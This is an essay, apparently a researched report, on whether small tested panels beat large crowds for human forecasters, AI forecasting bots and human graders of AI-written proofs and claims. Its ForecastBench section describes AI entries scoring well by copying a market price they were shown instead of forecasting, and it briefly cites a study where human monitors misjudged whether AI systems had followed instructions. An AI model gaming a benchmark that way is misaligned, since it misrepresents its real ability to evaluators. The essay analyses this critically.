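Metaculus published the forecasts and the reasoning behind them before the first outcomes were known, so it could not report which group was more accurate. No one seems to have published scores since, although at least the 2023 answers should be available by now. Anyone scoring the forecasts will need to recombine them using the same formula for both groups, because the report gives the median for the Pros and the weighted Metaculus Prediction for the public. Otherwise, the formulas could account for some of the difference in accuracy.

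The closest thing to a score comparing the two groups comes from a leaderboard that Metaculus built to rank AI models, which includes its Pros and its Community Prediction as human baselines. On one version, the Pros appear to have about 36 points and the community about 22, with OpenAI's GPT-4o set at zero. The points are roughly differences in logarithmic score multiplied by 100, so a 14-point lead means giving about 15% more probability to what happened, for example 69% instead of 60%.

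That would be a useful advantage, but it is an indirect estimate. The Pros answer only about 100 questions in each of the site's bot tournaments, as Metaculus explains, while the community answers many others. The scoring system links the two through AI models that forecast on both sets. If the models do unusually badly on the kinds of questions that Metaculus gives its Pros, the Pros will look better than they are. (Teams of ten Pros have also outscored the best bots in each season reported so far, though Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* puts the spring 2026 lead within the range of chance.)

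### The outsiders who won on Foretell

An official elite does not always include the best forecasters available. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, ran a public forecasting site called Foretell from 2020. For its second season, in 2021, Foretell recruited 50 professional forecasters, trained them and paid them monthly. *Foretell's Pro Forecasters Gear Up for Season 02* (Pineda, 2021) reports that most had taken part extensively in the first season and scored well on at least ten questions. A few places went to people who ranked highly on other sites.

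A team called Samotsvety, whose core was the forecasters Nuño Sempere, Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland, finished far ahead of them. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* gives these relative Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Season | Samotsvety | Second-best team | Official professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.912 | −0.062 | none yet |
| 2021 | −3.259 | −0.889 | −0.267 |

All of these numbers come from the winners. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, which Samotsvety's Yagudin co-wrote, reports a fourfold lead over the official team. Samotsvety's own figures put its score at about four times that of the second-best team and twelve times that of the professionals.

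Neither ratio shows that the team was four or twelve times as accurate. Two Brier scores on one question can differ by at most 2, so a relative score of −3.259 must be a total over several questions. A team can build up a bigger total with the same skill by answering more questions. If Foretell averaged its professionals' totals, the less active of the 50 would have pulled the average towards zero. The scores also don't show how accurate a combined forecast from all 50 would have been.

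Samotsvety won two seasons in a row, and its members also took four of the top five individual places in 2021, so luck is a less likely explanation. The case is poor evidence for large crowds because the winner was a tiny group of proven forecasters. It is better evidence that ten scored questions and a lot of activity are a weak basis for choosing an elite, and that a buyer should stay open to forecasters outside it. Foretell's successors seem to have done so. Several people on Samotsvety's roster later became official professionals there, and some became superforecasters.

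### What a buyer can conclude

The Metaculus evidence is fairly clear that an organisation with a busy crowd should keep everyone and give more weight to people with good records, rather than replace the crowd with its five best members. The gain from weighting is hard to predict, since the Metaculus Prediction's advantage ranged from almost nothing in 2021 to about a quarter on AI questions.

An organisation without a crowd can't assume that opening a question to the public will attract one. The Metaculus re-analysis covered only questions with at least 50 forecasters, while the Our World in Data questions averaged 19 forecasters despite $20,000 in prizes. Hiring forecasters guarantees that somebody will answer a narrow question that few volunteers find interesting. I would hire at least ten, and preferably 20, because groups of five did badly on Metaculus even when their members had good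 track records.

The contract should also require updates. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Pro Forecaster Program*, which descends from Foretell, asks its professionals to forecast every week if possible and at least every two weeks. INFER's *Pro Forecasters*, from an earlier stage of the same programme, offered $200 a month for eight to ten hours of work. At that rate, 20 forecasters would cost $4,000 a month, and the Our World in Data prize money would have paid them for five months. Famous forecasters may charge far more. One reader of the Metaculus analysis imagined $200 an hour, eight to ten times INFER's rate.

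Buyers may want professional forecasters for their explanations as well as their probabilities. Metaculus' *Pro Forecasters* describes a project for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which Pros revised their forecasts as avian influenza and measles spread, and explained their reasoning in monthly reports. A buyer who receives only the median of anonymous forecasts has no one to ask follow-up questions. None of the accuracy comparisons measures the value of the Pros' explanations.

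If the budget allows, hiring a professional panel while keeping the crowd is probably the safest choice. If the professionals forecast before seeing the crowd's answer, the buyer can score the panel, the crowd and a weighted combination of the two on the same questions and days. After a season or two, those scores would be a better guide than either company's published results to whether the panel is worth its fee.

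## Small and large teams of AI forecasters

Metaculus also runs tournaments for AI systems, which test the effect of team size more cleanly than its comparison of top users with the whole crowd. People's old forecasts distorted that comparison, but AI systems can avoid this problem by answering every question on schedule.

### How FutureEval works

Metaculus runs a tournament series called FutureEval for AI forecasters, which it calls bots. Three times a year, it offers $50,000 in prizes for forecasts on 300 to 500 questions. Developers write programs that typically search the news, give what they find to one or more language models, and submit a probability to the site. In spring 2026, a new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed after 90 minutes. One question was whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March.

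That season had 173 bots. Metaculus entered more than a third of them itself to compare language models. Its bots all used the same prompt of about 30 lines, and many ran on older models.

Ten Pro Forecasters served as the human benchmark. They answered a random sample of the bots' questions, 99 of which counted. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus hid those forecasts from the bots. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of the three days, so they may have had slightly more recent news.

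Metaculus chose the bot team by ranking the bots on their total score on the questions the Pros did not answer and taking the top ten. Ranking them on the shared questions would have favoured bots that were lucky on them. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to the outcome that occurred:

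score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the bots forecast 70% and the Pros forecast 75%, the bots score −6.9 if the event happens. If it doesn't, they score +18.2, because they gave "no" a 30% chance and the Pros gave it 25%. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did.

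### Ten bots against all of them

In spring 2026, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, with differences too small to show which size was best. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten bots and levelled off at around 50. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar pattern for the next season, when a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

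Both summer scores measure a bot team against the same Pros, so the difference between them compares the two bot teams directly. The team of the ten best bots gave the actual outcome about 12.5% more probability than the full crowd did, for example 68% instead of 60%.

This is a much clearer win for a small elite than Metaculus found among its human users, whose top 5 to 30 never clearly beat the whole crowd. Stale forecasts can't explain the win, since all the bots answered within the same 90 minutes. The bots' ranking was also more reliable than the site's old reputation score, because it used about 200 questions that most of the leading bots had answered. But the crowd was weaker than one made up of serious competitors would have been, because Metaculus had entered many simple bots for research.

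A few bad forecasts barely move a median, but a majority of bad forecasts can move it a lot. Suppose the Pros and ten strong bots all give an event a 90% chance, while some weaker bots miss an important news report and say 70%. If the team includes nine weak bots, its median is still 90%. With eleven, the median is 70%, and if the event happens, the team's score drops from 0 to −25. In practice, bots get worse gradually down the ranking, so adding weaker bots shifts the median gradually. Weak bots do the most damage when they err in the same direction. If half of the weak bots said 70% and half said 97%, the median would stay at 90%.

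Bots may share errors because many use the same few models. In Metaculus' spring survey of outside developers, the ten highest-placed respondents all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and nine used GPT-5.4. If that model misinterprets the detailed wording of a question, several bots will probably make the same mistake. By the formula for correlated errors, ten equally good bots whose errors correlate at 0.8 are equivalent to only 1.2 independent bots.

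Many bots also combine several of their own forecasts into one submission, which leaves less random error for a team to remove. The developer of nostreambot, which came 11th in spring, included xAI's model Grok because its errors were less correlated with those of the other models. Metaculus suggests testing teams of strong bots that complement one another, instead of adding the next bot in the ranking.

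### The contest with the Pros

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

(The summer interval is an estimate from Wilson's p-value of 0.935.)

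The Pros' lead showed no clear trend over the first four comparisons, then almost disappeared between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. That change is about four standard errors, far too large to be luck. Better models and better software around them each account for some of it. In most earlier seasons, at least one of Metaculus' own single-prompt bots finished in the top ten, but the best of them came 18th in spring 2026.

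Neither of the 2026 scores is statistically distinguishable from zero, though this does not prove a tie. The summer result looks closer, but its wider interval is consistent with a real gap of several points in either direction. Metaculus sells its Pros' forecasts, so it has little commercial reason to understate their lead.

Individually, the Pros were still ahead. Nine of the ten outscored every bot on the shared questions in spring, though only four did in summer. Since the spring teams nearly tied, combining forecasts must have helped the bots more than the Pros. One likely reason is that the Pros could see one another's forecasts, which tends to make errors more alike, while the bots worked separately. So even if the bots shared many errors because of their shared models, they still had plenty of individual error for the median to remove.

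Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition for people and AI systems with about fifty questions a season. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by late August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares these standings to exhibition results. With so few questions and hundreds of entrants, luck strongly influences who finishes at the top.

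### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe its two kinds of questions in *ForecastBench*. Software uses public databases to generate "dataset questions", such as whether protests in Niger will increase by at least 10%. "Market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

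Two human panels, one of superforecasters and one of members of the public, answered 200 questions. The superforecasters' median forecast was more accurate than the best AI model (p < 0.001), while the best models only roughly matched the public's median. By October 2025, the public had fallen to 22nd on the leaderboard. Superforecasters still led with a Brier score of 0.162, compared with 0.202 for GPT-4.5, after adjustment for the difficulty of the questions. (ForecastBench uses the 0 to 1 version of the score, so the Brier scores here are double its published figures.)

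In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

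The AI systems and the superforecasters did not answer the same questions. The superforecasters gave their forecasts in July 2024, and the institute has since estimated how the two groups would compare on newer questions. It acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable over time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated, so ForecastBench leaves out much of what the company sells. That criticism is fair, but it applies less to FutureEval, where ten Pros could discuss the same questions that the bots answered in the same week. Good Judgment cited the Pros' large lead over AI as evidence for its argument. Less than two months later, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the near-tie of spring 2026.

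### Copying the market price

Another problem with the market questions is that entrants see the source market's price from ten days before forecasts are due, so a system can do well by repeating a human crowd's forecast. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used the benchmark's data to calculate how far copying would get an entrant. On the benchmark's index, where higher is better and always saying 50% scores 50, the results on market questions were:

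| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The benchmark's own models did little better than always forecasting 50% when they weren't given the market price. They improved by about 16 points when they were given it, but would still have done better by copying it unchanged. Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due, which is more accurate than the older price entrants saw. Of these entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

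The objection is therefore strong against most AI entries but weaker against Cassi's system, which beat the score for copying by nearly six points. Dominus gives the system a p-value of 0.004 against the market price, left uncorrected because the Forecasting Research Institute had already singled the system out. But the institute singled it out for coming top on much of the same data, so some of its apparent edge may be luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey respondent who similarly argues that, with enough AI entries, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

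The superforecasters also had the market prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations. On the 57 resolved market questions from their round, they scored 0.166 and the market scored 0.201. Both the superforecasters and Cassi's system may well have improved on a crowd's forecast, but these results don't show how well either would do without one. FutureEval is better evidence of what bots can do on their own, because many of its questions have no public price to copy.

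### What a small human elite still adds

Choosing a few proven forecasters over a large crowd also works when the forecasters are bots. A small elite team without humans can now be accurate on short-term questions with clear answers.

Simple averaging with the Pros' forecasts would have improved the bot team's spring 2026 score by about one point, to about −0.2, which is no better than the Pros scored alone. One point corresponds to about 1% more probability on the actual outcome. If d is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome, the average of their forecasts beats the midpoint of their scores by at most 100 × d²/8 points. The spring confidence interval implies that d was typically about 0.18, so the gain over the midpoint is at most 0.4 points. A better way of combining the teams' forecasts might have gained more, and one season of 99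 questions leaves a wide margin of error.

Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do a week of human research in half an hour. For an organisation with hundreds of routine questions, it makes more sense to have a human panel check a sample of the AI forecasts than to use the panel as the main source.

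Human forecasters probably still have an advantage on some harder questions, including conditional ones, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander they thought AI systems were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. Good Judgment also expects people to keep an advantage where data are sparse and conditions are changing, but it has a commercial interest in saying so, and neither benchmark tests this well.

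Neither people nor bots have a good record of forecasting AI progress. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by the end of the year. AI solved one in November. A panel combining the best people and bots would have made the same mistake.

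## The case for small, tested panels to grade AI answers that can be checked

AI developers need people to judge whether their systems' answers are correct. Like forecasting managers, they can pay a few proven people or many untested ones. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reports that every practitioner in the study described choosing annotators as a problem, and that cost and time kept several of them from using experts regularly.

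The argument for a small panel applies to answers whose correctness someone can establish independently of the grader, such as a proof or a factual claim. It has five premises:

1. Graders differ in accuracy.
2. The differences persist from one batch of work to the next.
3. A test on items with known answers reveals them.
4. The best graders keep their advantage on items that nobody has checked.
5. A few of the best graders, combined, beat many untested ones.

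Forecasting tournaments support the general pattern. Accurate GJP forecasters tended to stay accurate and could be identified from their scores, and two elite teams beat a crowd of more than 300. But tournaments can't show how much graders differ, because finding a mistake in a finished proof is different work from estimating the chance of a treaty. They also can't show whether a test resembles the real job or how often graders make the same mistakes, so all three questions need evidence from grading.

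### How much graders differ

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people $2 an article to say whether a human or an AI model had written it. The researchers knew the answers because they had generated the AI half of the articles themselves. On the first 60 articles, four people who did not use AI for writing were right 52.5% of the time, slightly better than guessing. Five people who often used it for writing were right about 95% of the time. The non-users were almost as confident, rating their certainty at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for the frequent users.

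The researchers found their good graders partly by luck. They started with five people from varied backgrounds, one of whom did almost perfectly. They then recruited four more with experience similar to that person's, and all four did well. Relevant practice therefore helped identify good graders here, although self-rated expertise did not predict how well GJP's forecasters would do. The study had only nine graders, most of them chosen from opposite extremes, so it shows that graders can differ enormously but not how much a typical pool of applicants varies.

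The differences are probably smaller among people who have already passed a demanding selection. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had 13 judges grade more than 5,000 AI-written proofs. All the judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs separately and agreed on 90.4% of those. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each has an error rate of p and their errors are independent,

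0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²,

which gives an error rate of about 5%.

This estimate could be too low. If both judges missed the same subtle flaws in 5% of the proofs, they could still agree 90.4% of the time while each had a true error rate of about 10%. This is a realistic worry because most disagreements arose when one judge overlooked an error, and sometimes both must have overlooked it. Agreement between graders is therefore a poor substitute for a test with known answers.

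### Whether good graders stay good

Russell's five good graders went on to judge four more batches of 60 articles. The researchers changed the AI model or tried to disguise its writing. These are the percentages each grader got right:

| Grader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 83 |
| 2 | 98 | 75 | 88 | 90 | 88 |
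| 3 | 90 | 100 | 97 | 58 | 48 |
| 4 | 92 | 92 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 97 | 93 | 97 | 97 | 97 |

Most of the graders stayed far above chance, but their ranking changed a lot. An organisation that hired the top three after the first batch would have chosen graders 1, 2 and 5 and missed grader 4, who made no mistakes in the last two batches. Grader 3 did well on the first three batches but fell to chance on o1-pro, a newer model, because they relied too much on informal writing as a sign of a human author. No one could have predicted this from the earlier scores. A good record seems to predict accuracy on similar material, but it can stop doing so when a new AI model comes out.

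Combining the five verdicts protected the panel from these lapses. The graders were right 91% of the time on average, but their majority verdict was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. Independent errors would have led to one or two wrong majority verdicts, so the graders seem to have shared few mistakes.

*Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) tested whether success on some known items carries over to others. People compared the quality of videos, and the researchers used one set of known items to reject 38.8% of the submissions. People whose submissions were accepted passed a second set, hidden in the same sessions, in 97.5% of cases. This supports using known items to judge how carefully someone is working today. It is weaker evidence of how carefully they will work next month, and rating videos takes less expertise than checking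 a proof.

### Three good graders or fifteen ordinary ones

Suppose a company can hire three graders who are each right 90% of the time or fifteen untested graders who are each right 75% of the time, and takes the majority verdict. If errors are independent, all three good graders are right on 0.9³ = 72.9% of items, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 24.3%, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. For the fifteen, the chance that at least eight are right is 98.3%. The untested group is more accurate but takes five times as much work.

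Now suppose the fifteen graders share a misconception that affects 15% of items. Each grader is right only 20% of the time on those items and about 85% of the time on the others, which still averages 75%. The majority gets almost every ordinary item right and almost every affected item wrong, so its accuracy falls to 85%.

| | Independent errors | Misconception on 5% of items | Misconception on 15% of items | Worst possible overlap |
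|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three graders at 90% | 97.2% | 94.4% | impossible | 85% |
| Fifteen graders at 75% | 98.3% | 94.3% | 85.0% | 53% |

Accurate graders can share mistakes too, but they make fewer. Someone who is right 90% of the time can't hold a misconception this strong about 15% of items, because it would cause too many errors. Over 100 items, the three good graders make 30 mistakes in total. Their majority is wrong only when at least two of them make a mistake on the same item, so the panel can be wrong on at most 15 items, however the errors overlap. The fifteen graders make 375 mistakes, and a wrong majority requires eight, so they could be wrong on as many as 46 items.

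Real crowds seem to share many errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 online workers checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The workers came from a pool filtered for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority of about 5.5 verdicts per sentence raised accuracy to 80.6%, but five equally accurate graders whose errors were independent would have reached about 90%.

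The staffing example would produce about the same shortfall if a misconception covered a fifth of the sentences, so 15% is not far-fetched. But the shortfall may also be partly because Jain and colleagues counted every tie as a verdict of "inaccurate" and took their correct answers from other human raters, who could be wrong.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes a more extreme failure. Ten volunteers read what AI systems had written and judged whether the systems had followed instructions about how to do their work. The majority verdict was wrong in all 15 cases where the systems had complied. The test was deliberately hard, and the text may not have contained enough information to tell. If so, better graders would not have helped.

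Making up for low accuracy by adding graders is also expensive. If the true accuracy of Russell's weaker graders were 52.5% and their errors were independent, it would take about 650 of them to reach 90% accuracy by majority vote. At $2 each, they would cost $1,300 an article, compared with $10 for the five good graders.

Neither Russell and colleagues nor Jain and colleagues compared a tested panel with a large crowd on the same items. The claim that a few selected graders beat many untested ones therefore rests partly on this arithmetic and partly on GJP's results with forecasters. A company could test the claim cheaply by having both groups grade a few hundred items with known answers.

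### What a good test costs

A known-answer test mixes items whose answers the organiser already knows into a grader's work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, conclude that these items need highly certain answers and should look like ordinary ones. Graders who can spot the test items may take care only on those. In experiments with online workers, such items provided more information about people's behaviour than standard attention checks. The organiser also has to hide the answers. After retesting workers who had behaved suspiciously, the video researchers recommended making sure a file's metadata doesn't reveal the expected answer.

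One way to make test items with known answers is to plant errors. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, 639 people looked for 12 planted errors in AI-assisted writing, including invented citations and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and caught 54% on average. Planted errors should resemble the mistakes AI systems make. In mathematics, for example, AI systems often prove the routine steps in detail and skip over the hardest one, so a test full of algebra slips would measure the wrong skill.

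Even experts' answers can be wrong. *NewsBench* (2026) reports only moderate agreement among experts checking factual claims in AI-written news. A fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had marked true and an AI judge had marked false. In 60% of these cases, the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a stronger model re-examined 40 proofs on which cheaper AI judges and a human grader disagreed, and its grade differed from the human's on 45% of them. The stronger model could also be wrong, but an organiser should recheck any test item that several good graders get "wrong" in the same way.

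Many tests are too short to find the best graders. *SafeTutors* (2026) used a ten-item test with a pass mark of about eight, and 24 of its 33 crowd workers passed. Such a test screens out people who are guessing, but someone who is right 75% of the time has about an even chance of passing.

| Test | Pass mark | Chance a 90% grader passes | Chance a 75% grader passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items | 8 | 93% | 53% |
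| 20 items | 17 | 87% | 23% |
| 100 items | 84 | 98% | 2% |

The 20-item test works poorly when most applicants are weaker graders. If one applicant in five grades 90% of items correctly and the rest grade 75% correctly, only 49% of those who pass will be the better graders. With 100 items, 92% will be. Smaller differences in accuracy require even longer tests, because on 100 items an 85% grader ties with or beats a 90% grader about one time in six. As with forecasters, the top scorers will also have been a little lucky, so their later accuracy will usually be somewhat lower than their test scores.

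Testing fifteen applicants on 100 items takes 1,500 judgments. A panel of three then needs twelve fewer judgments per item than the full fifteen, so it makes up for the testing after 125 items, not counting the work of preparing the test. *MultiProSE* (2025), a project that labelled Arabic texts for sentiment and emotion, tested 15 candidates on 100 texts with known labels, required more than 70% accuracy on both tasks, and hired the three highest scorers.

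### Estimating error rates without the answers

Organisers can also learn about graders from items whose answers nobody knows. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each person's error rates from the pattern of agreement and disagreement, and *Data Annotation as Measurement* still cites it for finding weak annotators. Each grader gets two error rates, one for passing wrong answers and one for failing right ones, because a lenient grader and a harsh grader make different mistakes. The method works in rounds:

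1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each grader's verdicts with these guesses to estimate the grader's two error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose half of all answers are right. A careful grader passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, while two careless graders each pass 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Now suppose the careful grader fails an answer that the other two pass. If the answer is right, the chance of these three verdicts is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032. If it is wrong, the chance is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. The answer therefore has only an 18% chance of being right, even though two of the three graders passed it.

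In its basic form, Dawid and Skene's method assumes that graders' errors are independent given the true answer. If twelve of fifteen graders share a misconception, the method may treat their view as the truth and assign higher error rates to the three who are correct. Including items with known answers, and holding those answers fixed, reduces this risk, but only if some of those items involve the misconception. The method is therefore more useful as a supplement to testing graders than as a replacement for it.

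For a small panel, a simpler formula may work just as well. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a plain majority vote beat Dawid–Skene in groups of 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators, because the more complicated model fitted random noise. If graders have already taken a test, the organiser can weight each vote by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the grader's accuracy. A 90% grader's vote then has a weight of 2.20 and a 75% grader's has 1.10, so if one 90% grader disagrees with two 75% graders, the evidence is evenly balanced.

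### First Proof's thirty referees

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, uses small expert panels to grade AI systems' work on problems that people have solved but not yet published. In October 2026, the project brought thirty experts together for two days to grade five systems' answers to ten problems (First Proof, 2026). According to its *Third Batch* (2026), the grading was double blind, and referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately.

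*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that two or three referees graded each submission. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. ProofCouncil, an academic team's software that calls several AI models, solved nine problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. MerLean solved four, Anthropic's Siege three and the open-weight system Humanize none. Negative scores gave systems a reason to submit nothing when unsure, and Siege declined to answer five problems.

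Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe how they ran the June round. The mathematicians who contributed each problem suggested referees who knew the field, and the organisers confirmed three per problem. Referees could ask one another mathematical questions but had to reach their own verdicts, which the editors then combined. When referees were unsure whether an error was minor or major, the organisers gave them a practical rule. An error was minor if the referee was so confident that a knowledgeable mathematician could fix it that nobody would need to check the correction. (*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the results of the two rounds, because the problems and the scoring changed.)

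First Proof therefore had a small group of qualified people who gave independent verdicts, but it chose its June referees for their expertise, not their scores on a test. Testing them would be difficult. The October round had at most 45 submissions, so the thirty referees wrote an average of no more than four or five reports each. At that rate, a referee would need more than 20 rounds to grade 100 solutions. An expert on von Neumann algebras also can't demonstrate much by grading geometry. In a field this specialised, organisers have to rely heavily on credentials where they could use a test in other fields.

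Past rounds could supply some test items. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test for AI graders from June solutions that every referee had called essentially flawless or every referee had said needed major revisions. The same solutions could test people who hadn't seen the published reports. But unanimous cases are probably easier, and the best graders may stand out mainly when referees disagree.

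Good referees are scarce, so their time matters too. Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived the project, told Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* that a main finding of the June round was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

### Running a panel

An organisation with a steady supply of checkable answers should start by testing applicants on about 100 already-checked answers from the work they will do. It should look at which mistakes they make as well as how many. Three people who each score 90% but all miss invented citations make a worse panel than three with the same score who miss different things.

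The graders should then judge each answer separately, before seeing the others' verdicts. If three graders are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on 73% of items, and only about one in 730 of those unanimous verdicts will be wrong. *RMA* (2026), which had at least three experts assess each of First Proof's earlier problems, called a result inconclusive unless all of them agreed. An organisation could accept unanimous verdicts and spend its remaining time on the other 27% of items.

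On those items, discussion is often better than a vote, because a grader who has found an error can show it to the others. Suppose three readers each catch 54% of errors, like the people in the planted-error study, and miss them independently. A majority vote would catch only 56%. If the panel instead counts any error that one reader finds and the others then confirm, it would catch 90%. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a similar process, in which two experts graded a proof separately on a scale from 0 to 7, then discussed it if their grades differed by more than a point. If graders still disagree after discussion, the organiser can weight their votes by test accuracy.

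AI graders can reduce the number of items that reach the panel. In Jain and colleagues' study, an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, better than the human majority. People did better only on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, getting 71.3% right compared with the AI's 60.5%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. But AI graders are poor at checking one another because they share mistakes too. The AI judges in *CulturalRiddles* (2026) shared about two-thirds of their errors.

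Graders need retesting after they join. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) describes a project in which 2% of the items annotators labelled were known items. When annotators' agreement fell below the required level, the organisers paused their work, made them retrain and qualify again, and reviewed the affected batches. At a rate of 2%, an annotator has to label 1,000 items to see 20 known ones, which is too slow to catch a sudden failure like grader 3's. Whenever the AI model changes, the organiser should test the panel on known items from the new model before relying on the panel's verdicts.

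## Where the comparison between forecasting and grading fails

A forecaster can correctly give an event a 70% chance, and the event may still not happen. A proof, however, is already right or wrong when the grader reads it, so a mistaken verdict means that the grader lacked some knowledge or did not look hard enough. Averaging and extremizing do little to correct either problem.

Extremizing makes sense when forecasters hold separate pieces of evidence. Three graders who each feel 70% sure that a proof is correct have all read the same pages, and they may all be unsure because none of them could follow the hardest step. Pushing their average towards 100% would only hide the fact that someone still needs to check that step.

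*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that a single false claim in the middle of a proof can leave every later step looking valid. Graders don't always do the work needed to find it. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of AI-written proofs in university mathematics, one expert marked down an answer that tried to explain a research paper, and admitted to not having fully read the paper. The low mark may well have been fair, but adding ten more graders who hadn't read the paper would not have made it more reliable.

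One advantage of a crowd is that it is more likely to include someone who knows a fact the other graders are missing. If 5% of mathematicians know that a cited theorem is false, a panel of three has a 14% chance of including one of them, and a group of 60 has a 95% chance. In a majority vote, though, the roughly three people who know will be outvoted. The group's size helps only if one person's objection can overrule the vote, and a single specialist could raise the same objection for much less money. So the forecasting formulas don't apply well to grading, but there is still a case for using a small panel.

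### Generalists and specialists

GJP's superforecasters used public information to forecast treaties, elections and refugee numbers. Some of their skill carried over from one subject to the next, while specialist knowledge carries over much less.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check six benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with reference answers. They matched every problem to someone who worked in its subfield. They could review only 56 of the 70 research-level problems in one benchmark, CritPt, because they ran out of people with the right expertise. One CritPt problem asked for the lowest energy of a system of interacting spins without saying which of two common conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. A clever generalist would probably have missed the ambiguity and thought the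 problem had a single numerical answer.

Even Dekoninck and colleagues, whose judges were all olympiad-level mathematicians, kept some of them away from undergraduate problems they weren't qualified to grade.

A company therefore can't hire three top graders and use them in every field. With ten fields and three graders in each, it needs 30 people, and each will have fewer test items on which to build a record, which makes selection harder and more expensive. These difficulties don't favor a large crowd, whose members would also have missed the two conventions.

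### One verdict instead of months of updates

Tournament forecasters skipped questions they knew nothing about and revised their other forecasts as news came in, whereas a grader takes the next item in the queue and usually decides once. Graders therefore can't benefit from updating as superforecasters did, so an elite panel's advantage may be smaller in grading, though superforecasters were already ahead in a question's first week.

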